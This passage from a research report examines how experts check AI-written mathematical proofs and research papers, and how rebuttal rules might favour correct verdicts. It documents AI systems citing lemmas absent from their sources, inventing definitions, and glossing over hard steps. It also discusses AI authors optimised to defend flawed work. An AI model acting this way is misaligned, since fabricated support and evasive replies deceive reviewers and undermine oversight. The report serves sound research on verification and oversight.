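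The published summaries describe only two papers on which referees recommended different grades. One referee thought ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions to its wording. The referees of its answer to problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. In the summaries of more than 20 other papers, every referee who made a recommendation made the same one. The summaries of the rest omit some individual grades, so referees could have disagreed on more papers.

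The referees agreed with each other far more than conference reviewers do, partly because they were mostly judging correctness and not significance. But they worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

### What was wrong with the rejected proofs

Problem 3 can be stated with coins. Each coin lands heads with probability *p* and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least *p* with probability at least *p*. With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, at least two coins must land heads, which happens only 35.2% of the time, so 0.4 fails. The difficult cases are values of *p* up to 1/3.

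ProofCouncil proved the statement for some of these values, including a family that seems to be new, and passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a purported proof for all of them. The two human authors' main method had worked only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that reaching 1/3 would be very hard. ChatGPT's proof depended on two lemmas attributed to published sources. The referees could not find either lemma in those sources, and noted that even a slightly weaker version of one would prove a form of an open conjecture.

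Other rejected papers failed in more varied ways.

| Problem and system | What the paper did | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove | The cited paper contains no such theorem |
| 4, Princeton | Stated two false inequalities on its first page | Enlarging every length by a factor *c* multiplies one side by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵ |
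| 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere | The exact wording of the cited result |
| 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Replaced the crucial step with an appeal to "standard arguments" | Standard arguments are not enough, and the cited works are irrelevant |
| 10, Princeton | Invented a definition of the central concept | The source it cited is older than the general definition |

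The scaling test takes a minute. If the two sides of an inequality grow at different rates, the inequality will fail for large enough or small enough shapes. The error in problem 5 is much harder to catch. The paper identified the step as the key point but justified it with the wrong citation, and the editors thought a non-specialist would struggle to isolate the mistake.

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed across the reports that the systems tended to prove routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. This can mislead referees who judge a paper by sampling it, because most of the steps they sample will be fine.

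In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, including Abouzaid (2026), later turned some of these reports into a test for AI checkers, with 16 proofs and 24 errors that the experts had identified. At least one proof therefore had more than one error, so a system could have answered one error well and still been defending a broken proof. Their checker splits a proof into short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and judges them separately. At every level of precision (the share of its complaints that were right), it found more of the errors than a model that read the whole proof at once.

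### What a reply could have changed

No AI system could respond to its referees. The people who supplied the problems had an advantage here, because a specialist had refereed each of their solutions before the test and some had revised theirs in response.

A reply would have made little difference for many papers. Five of the 19 rejected papers contained an admission that the solution was partial or had a gap, and two were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer. Another 17 papers had passed, which under the organisers' test meant that the referees did not need to see their corrections.

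A second round would have mattered most for the three papers graded "major revisions" and for ProofCouncil's disputed answer to problem 8. That answer relied on a supposedly published fact, but one of the works it cited proves only a special case and another is unrelated. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time on it. They came up with some ideas for a proof, but agreed that completing one would take substantial work. If they had been able to ask ProofCouncil for a proof, a valid one would have repaired the paper. But the system might instead have produced another false citation, or a long argument in which the same gap was harder to see, and the referees would have needed still more time to find the error.

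On problem 10, one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's paper. An AI system could attempt the repair overnight, but someone would still have to check it.

Sometimes a short reply would have saved time. A referee of UCLA's answer to problem 2 found one step unclear, but it later turned out to follow immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. According to Abouzaid, one of the test's main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

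The organisers scheduled a third batch for August to October 2026. In June they expected its process to resemble that of the second, which allowed one submission and no replies. Their announcement did not mention revision.

### Two audits of OpenAI's mathematics

Refereeing was slower for OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises 18 assessments of the ten proofs and reports that no confirmed substantive error remains in any main result. The reviewers checked some proofs much more thoroughly than others, and three proofs had only one assessment. Sienicki and Sienicki also organised the project and wrote part of the material they summarise.

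A reviewer of the result on quantum parallel repetition objected that a condition in a lemma was the wrong way round. The condition is that the average probability of failing a round is greater than some number *δ*, and the paper marks failure with a bar over a symbol. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned failure into success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. The reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

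This helpful update came from rereading the paper, not from a persuasive author. An author could have corrected the mistake in one sentence, but a reviewer who still had the corrupted text and received only a confident assurance that the formula was right would have been justified in rejecting that assurance.

The result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture remained in doubt. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the proof as incompletely verified and refuse to average the two recommendations.

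Other mathematicians can also confirm a result without discussing its proof. One of the ten results concerns finding the point of a lattice (a regular grid in *n* dimensions) closest to a given point. OpenAI showed that, under a standard kind of assumption, it is hard even to get within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the shortest distance. Song claims in a later preprint that it is hard to get within a factor of almost *n*^(1/8), which is a much looser target. Any method that met the tighter target would also meet the looser one, so if Song is right and the two papers define the problem in the same way, OpenAI's conclusion is right too, even if its own proof is flawed.

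In November, Liu (2026) reported in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a checking tool called OSVerify had found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

The two reports are consistent because they cover different papers and use different standards. Liu attributes the eleven preprints to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, so they are separate from the ten August papers. Sienicki and Sienicki counted only confirmed, substantive errors in main results, so a paper whose main conclusion survived revision might well have passed. In this report's terms, a referee who accepted the main claim of one of the eleven papers would have been correct despite missing a mistake.

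Liu, of Stanford's mathematics department, helped build OSVerify and so has an interest in its success. Eleven papers on prominent problems also can't show how common mistakes are in the other manuscripts.

### Fewer proofs for experts to read

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, in which one AI agent searches a proof section by section for possible errors. A second agent decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

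They separated the two jobs because they expected a specific objection to be easier to judge than an entire proof. In a test on First Proof solutions, the same model had an AUC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific suspected errors. This is encouraging for exchanges with an author, because an author's reply also concerns a specific objection. However, the model judged each objection against the proof alone, with nobody arguing that the objection was mistaken.

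The tool also saves expert time. If a share *p* of the proofs is valid, and the tool rejects a share *r* of the invalid proofs and *m* of the valid ones, then for each valid proof that gets through, experts have to read an average of

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *m*))

proofs. Suppose that one proof in ten is valid. With no filter, experts read ten proofs for each valid one. On First Proof solutions, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid proofs while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones, which would cut the number to about five. Taking a majority of repeated AI verdicts rejected 36% and would leave about seven. Nie and colleagues used weak models on purpose, to imitate problems beyond a checker's own ability, so current models may do better. Even so, the experts in this example would still face four invalid proofs for each valid one, and the tool would have already removed the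 easiest to reject.

### Repairs that need refereeing again

Liu describes one proof that went through several rounds. The mathematician Tang used AI to write a proof that two constructions in algebra, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, coincide. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the argument and the company's Codex system reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error.

GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof again.

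Liu does not say whether the repair introduced the second error or the original proof already contained it. If the repair introduced it, the revised proof was effectively a new work, and the referee needed to check more than whether it answered the old objection. If the original proof contained it, the first round of review stopped too early. In either case, a referee who approved the repair because it answered the objection would have accepted a broken proof.

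Three clean reviews from related AI systems may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the systems can miss the same errors. In another of Liu's cases, he and two colleagues used AI to produce a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by systems from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in an early draft, and OSVerify then found one that affected three places. If each round had had an independent 20% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only about 7% of the time. The checks were probably either worse than that at finding this error or far from independent.

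In these cases, AI systems reviewed other AI systems' work, so the cases provide little evidence about how human referees would respond to a repair. Liu also chose the cases to show what OSVerify can do. Cases where OSVerify wrongly flagged a sound repair, or missed an error that a person later found, would give a fairer picture.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A machine-checked proof can still need refereeing. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, from September 2026, came with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines and a 166-page manuscript that experts found hard to learn from. The result is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu points out that the Navier–Stokes prize problem concerns a fluid without such a force.

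Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the statement that Lean checked, the theorem in the written paper, and the achievement that the developer advertised. Readers can easily confuse these, but Lean guarantees only the checked statement.

Critics have raised two doubts about the Navier–Stokes proof. Liu records a dispute about whether the formal statement matches the informal one. If it doesn't, Lean has certified the wrong theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a different solution from the paper's. In that case, the theorem could be true and Lean's certificate sound, but the paper's argument would still be unchecked.

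The second doubt matters for any exchange with the author. Suppose a referee can't follow a step on page 90 and asks for an explanation. The author replies that Lean has verified the theorem. That may be true, and the referee may reasonably become more confident in the theorem. But if the Lean proof takes a different route, the reply provides no evidence that the step is valid. A referee who was asked whether the paper's argument works should keep the objection open.

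Liu's notes from November mention no resolution of the dispute. They also describe a newer claim, a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown without an outside force, which Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted on 20 November with about 600,000 lines of Lean to support it. When Liu wrote, nobody had checked the proof independently, and part of the argument depended on numerical calculations they had not yet released.

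### Research without a formal check

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study of two unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for both, but the questions' original authors rejected the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

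Two cases are too few to estimate how often AI-written papers deserve acceptance. The experts who judged them had also worked on the same question and might have preferred their own approach, although they were better placed than anyone to notice a weak experiment. The outcome does show that competent engineering can still produce research that specialists reject. If a reviewer doubts that the experiments address the question, a reply reporting another completed experiment should not reassure them.

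The referees in First Proof had a similar advantage, because every problem already had a human solution that they could compare with an AI system's answer. They rejected confidently written false proofs after a single reading, without needing to question the author. If a result were new, referees would have less to compare it with, and a plausible reply from the author would carry more weight in their verdict.

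None of these projects recorded experts' verdicts on an AI system's work both before and after letting the system reply, so they can't show whether its replies would have produced more helpful updates than harmful ones. When a later round corrected a verdict, the work itself had usually been checked again. The reviewers who found the missing bar looked at the typeset page, and OSVerify searched Tang's whole proof again after the repair.

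## Rules of exchange that could favour correct replies

Rules of exchange set how long an author's reply to reviewers may be, what it may contain and who judges it. A rule favours correct replies if it raises *a*, the share of rejected sound works that are accepted because of a reply, or lowers *x*, the same share for rejected flawed works. Conferences already use several rules that might do this, but none seems to have measured their effect on whether verdicts are correct.

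### Naming the decisive objections first

NeurIPS's 2026 timetable gave area chairs from 13 to 22 July to write their initial meta-reviews, and then gave authors until 27 July to reply. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* tells area chairs that their list of key objections is in effect a promise that authors need not worry about anything left off it. The area chair can still reject the paper if the replies are inadequate.

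The list should lower *x* by making evasion harder. Answering the minor points well gains an author little if the area chair listed only a possible error in the main proof. The area chair also decides what counts as an adequate answer before seeing the reply, so a fluent reply can't influence that decision. The list should also raise *a*, because an author whose paper is sound can see which misunderstanding to clear up.

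The list of objections needs to be short. Suppose a sound paper's authors can satisfy a reviewer on any single objection 90% of the time, and a flawed paper's authors can bluff successfully about the real flaw 40% of the time. If the list contains only the objection that matters, *a* is 90% and *x* is 40%. Adding two unrelated objections, which either group can answer 90% of the time, cuts *a* to 73% and *x* to 32%. The ratio between them is still 2.25, so a convincing set of answers is no stronger evidence that a paper is sound, and fewer sound papers get through.

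Promising to accept a paper once the listed objections are answered is risky if nobody noticed the worst error. Reviewers in the medical trials missed about two-thirds or more of the major errors, and an area chair who kept the promise would accept a paper even if it still had errors that were not on the list. A developer could avoid this by requiring good answers to the listed objections without promising to release the work in return.

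NeurIPS hoped the early meta-reviews would focus the discussion and leave area chairs with only a quick edit at the end. It had apparently published no results from the pilot by November 2026.

### Limits on length

CCN, a computational neuroscience conference, allows replies of up to 5,000 characters per review, half of NeurIPS's limit, and asks authors to focus on the critical concerns.

A short reply is easier to check. A reviewer who has two hours and needs ten minutes per claim can check 12 claims. If the reply makes 37 claims and its defence of a flawed proof depends on one false claim, a reviewer who picks claims at random has a 32% chance of checking that one. If the reply makes only 12 claims, the reviewer can check them all. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems lost their advantage over human debaters when they had to keep their messages short. This is only indirect evidence for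 a length limit, because the systems also had to write slowly and the listeners were judging policies.

A length limit can also lower *a*, because the algebra for a missing step may not fit on a page. Under one version of CoRL's *instruction for rebuttal*, replies are limited to one page, reviewers are instructed not to request additional experiments, and authors may ignore any such requests. A sound paper that lacks a convincing comparison is therefore unlikely to be saved by adding one in the reply. For an AI author, it might be better to limit the arguments in the reply and leave more room for derivations and data.

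### Evidence a reviewer can inspect

A stricter rule would require the author to answer each decisive objection with something the reviewer can check, such as a derivation, a formal proof, or the code and data behind a result. This should lower *x*, because an invalid step has no valid derivation.

Conferences often make it hard to supply such evidence. NeurIPS, like CoRL, bans links in replies, and it also bars authors from uploading files. Its one exception is code that a reviewer has asked for, which authors can send to the area chair through an anonymous link. A reviewer who receives a new table under these rules usually has to take its numbers on trust.

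Code doesn't prove that an experiment happened as described, since an author can write a program that produces the desired table from invented data. Running the code also takes time, and NeurIPS advises reviewers to do so in an isolated environment in case it is unsafe. A better check would be for the developer to run the experiment on data that the AI author can't alter and give the reviewer the logs.

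*AI for Auto-Research* found that rebuttal systems could retrieve evidence and draft replies but generally could not run the new experiments reviewers requested. It recommends judging these systems partly by whether evidence supports their replies and whether readers can trace the revisions. RebuttalAgent's reply about additional experiments in "Section X.Y" would fail such a test because no such section would exist.

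A formal proof is the strongest evidence of this kind, provided that the formal theorem matches the written one, but it may be impractical to read. In *AI #196*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten its Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At a minute per line, the shorter version would still take about 1,270 hours to read. A referee can trust the theorem without reading the proof, but may get little help from it in understanding a particular step of the argument.

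True evidence can also mislead. The human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study often won with a wrong answer by choosing which genuine passages to quote. A reviewer therefore needs to be able to ask for particular evidence, as well as check what the author offers.

### Recording both verdicts

Reviewers could record their verdict, confidence and reasons before they see the reply, then do so again afterwards and identify anything that changed their mind. This might help some of them notice that they had changed a verdict without learning anything new, but it might make others more stubborn, since they would have to contradict a written opinion to change their verdict. A clearer benefit is that a developer who later discovers which works were flawed can use these records to calculate *a* and *x*.

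Conference records are often incomplete. Lu points out that some collections of peer reviews keep only the score given after the rebuttal. Researchers may then match that score with a review written before the rebuttal. In Lu's test, this mismatch changed which language model appeared best at predicting scores.

The record should also include each version of the work. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) explains that only authors and organisers can see ICLR 2026 revision histories. The public copy of an accepted paper is the camera-ready version, not the one the reviewers read. A search of the Internet Archive recovered the reviewed versions of just 16 accepted papers. Without the earlier version, an outsider can't tell whether a reviewer changed a verdict because of the author's argument or because the author had fixed the paper.

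### A judge who took no part

Reviewers who have argued with an author may concede to end the exchange, or defend an opinion they have already expressed. A judge who reads the work, the objections and the replies for the first time has neither motive.

Kim and Khashabi's experiment with language models gives some indirect support for this idea. At the rates they found, a judge who was right 70% of the time at first would be right 58% of the time after a challenge with full reasoning, but 65% of the time after a side-by-side comparison. However, a side-by-side comparison is not quite the same as a fresh judge, and people may behave differently from models. A fresh judge may also know the work less well than the reviewer who raised the objection.

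After the leak from OpenReview, ICLR 2026 used fresh judges for the whole conference. According to ICLR's account, the organisers learned of the bug behind the leak on the morning of 27 November 2025, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. An hour after that, the organisers heard that a dataset covering more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference, was already circulating. That afternoon they stopped reviewers from editing their reviews. Early the next morning they found that somebody had posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers.

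Besides the threats and attempted collusion, the organisers found that outsiders had offered reviewers bribes. Some reports suggested that people had known about the bug since 11 November, so the organisers couldn't trust any score that had changed during the discussion. They considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the workload would be unreasonable. By late evening on 28 November, they had restored every review's text and score to what they were at the start of the discussion and given each paper a new area chair.

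The new area chairs read the original reviews and everything authors and reviewers had written since to infer where the discussion would have ended. They worked in groups of three so they could consult each other on hard cases, and had until 6 January to finish. ICLR's chairs later reported that "the overall trend of acceptance based on reviewer opinions" was similar to previous years, which they took as a sign that the approach had worked.

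This is weak evidence about the value of rebuttals, because the new area chairs could read them. Replies may have affected the decisions as much as usual, through the area chairs instead of the scores. The area chairs were also trying to reproduce the normal outcome, as they had been told to, so we would expect the trend to look normal. The chairs published no figures for the comparison, and similarity to earlier years doesn't show that the decisions were correct in any year.

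*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as if it had accepted the papers with the highest average scores. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper changed their score by one step. A normal discussion might therefore have led ICLR to accept a noticeably different set of papers, even if the overall statistics stayed much the same.

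The reset also seems to have confused later research. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) describes its ICLR 2026 scores as the scores after the authors' replies and the discussion, although the organisers had restored the earlier ones. The episode still shows that a large conference can appoint fresh judges quickly, though the new judges could not question the authors and had to rely on a discussion that had already stopped.

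### An experiment with known answers

To test whether replies lead experts to correct verdicts, researchers could give experts both sound works and works with planted flaws. Each expert would read a work and record a verdict and any objections. The researchers would then choose the next step at random.

| Group | What the expert gets after the first verdict |
|---|---|
| No reply | The same extra time to reread the work |
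| Honest reply | Answers from an AI system instructed to admit any flaw it finds |
| Reply optimised to win | Answers from an AI system trained or selected to get works accepted |

The group with no reply is essential, because experts may correct their own mistakes on a second look. Experts in the other two groups would ask questions for a fixed number of rounds, perhaps three, and record a new verdict after each. Michael and colleagues' judges could stop when they liked. The experts should not know which kind of reply they are reading.

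NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* has a similar structure. For each paper, it randomly assigns a reviewer to work alone or with one of two kinds of help from a language model, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing what help the reviewer had. It tests help for reviewers rather than replies from authors, and it measures area chairs' opinions rather than whether verdicts are correct. But it shows that a large conference is willing to randomise part of its reviewing.

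The main outcome would be the change in the percentage of correct verdicts between the first reading and the last round, compared across the groups. The researchers should also report helpful and harmful updates separately, with each split into sound and flawed works.

If *p* is the typical accuracy and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect, each group needs roughly

16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

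verdicts. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 10-point difference at around 75% accuracy, the answer is 300 per group, or 900 in all. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 1,200 per group.

Suppose half the works in each group are flawed and experts are right 70% of the time on first reading. Of the 300 first verdicts, about 105 will be correct rejections of flawed works and 45 will be wrong rejections of sound ones. That should be enough to distinguish an *x* of 10% from an *x* of 25%, but the estimate of *a* would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The calculation assumes the verdicts are independent. If each expert judged five works in the same group, and the correctness of an expert's verdicts had a correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 420 verdicts. Assigning each expert's works to different groups would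 reduce this problem.

Planted flaws may be easier to spot or defend than natural ones, so the researchers should include some works with natural flaws, such as proofs that First Proof's referees rejected. Experts who know that many works are flawed may also be more suspicious than usual. The reply optimised to win is a fair test only if the system writing it is about as capable as the systems experts will have to oversee.

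### The same hours spent on a second reading

First Proof gives a rough idea of the time needed. Thirty mathematicians spent two days on about 100 readings of short proofs, or nearly five hours per reading if they worked eight hours a day. If a round of questions or a second look adds a total of two hours per verdict, 900 verdicts would take 6,300 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. That is expensive for an academic group but modest for a company that plans to rely on such exchanges.

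A developer also has to decide whether each exchange is a better use of money than paying another expert to read the same work without seeing the first review. In the earlier example, experts who are right 70% of the time judge 100 works, half of them sound. If two such experts make independent mistakes, they will agree on 58 works and be right about 49 of those. They will disagree on the other 42, and the developer won't know which expert is right.

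If the developer holds back every work that either expert rejects, it releases 4.5 flawed works instead of 15, but only 24.5 sound ones instead of 35. The total number of correct decisions is still 70, so the second reading doesn't improve overall accuracy, though it may be worthwhile if releasing flawed work is worse than holding back sound work. To make more correct decisions, the developer needs some way to settle the experts' disagreements, such as a third reading.

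The table compares this procedure with an exchange in which replies reverse 60% of the rejections of sound works. It assumes that each reading takes five hours and each exchange takes two, and that exchanges happen only for the 50 works that the first expert rejected.

| Procedure after the first reading | Extra expert hours per work | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
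| Exchange, *x* = 10% | 1 | 75.5 |
| Exchange, *x* = 40% | 1 | 65 |
| Second reading, and a third if they disagree, with independent mistakes | 7.1 | 78.4 |
| The same, with shared mistakes | 6.5 | 70.9 |

In the last row, each expert is right 95% of the time about half the works and 45% of the time about the rest. Extra readers add very little because they tend to be wrong about the same works. The exchange takes much less expert time and can be nearly as good as independent readings, but it makes verdicts worse if the AI author is good at defending flaws. The main risk of extra readings is wasting experts' time.

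*Twice-Told Critiques* found growing overlap between ICLR reviewers' criticisms, and the result held under every method of analysis it used. Independent readings may therefore be getting harder to obtain. Whole reviews of the same paper hardly became more similar between 2026 and 2027, so two reviews may look different and still make the same criticisms. A developer who pays for three readings may learn little more than one would have provided.

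Disagreement rates between conference committees don't measure how much a second reading would help with correctness. Huang cites an estimate from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment that about half of the variation in scores was subjective. A developer could avoid much of this subjectivity by asking experts only whether the main claims are sound.

A developer could also combine the two procedures by getting two independent readings first and questioning the AI author only when they disagree. In the example with independent mistakes, that would mean 42 exchanges for every 100 works. In each, one expert would have a reason to reject the work that the other had not noticed or had not accepted. A third expert could then read the work and judge whether the reply answered that objection. The AI author could not talk anyone out of a rejection on which both readers agreed, but a sound work that both had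 misunderstood would stay rejected.
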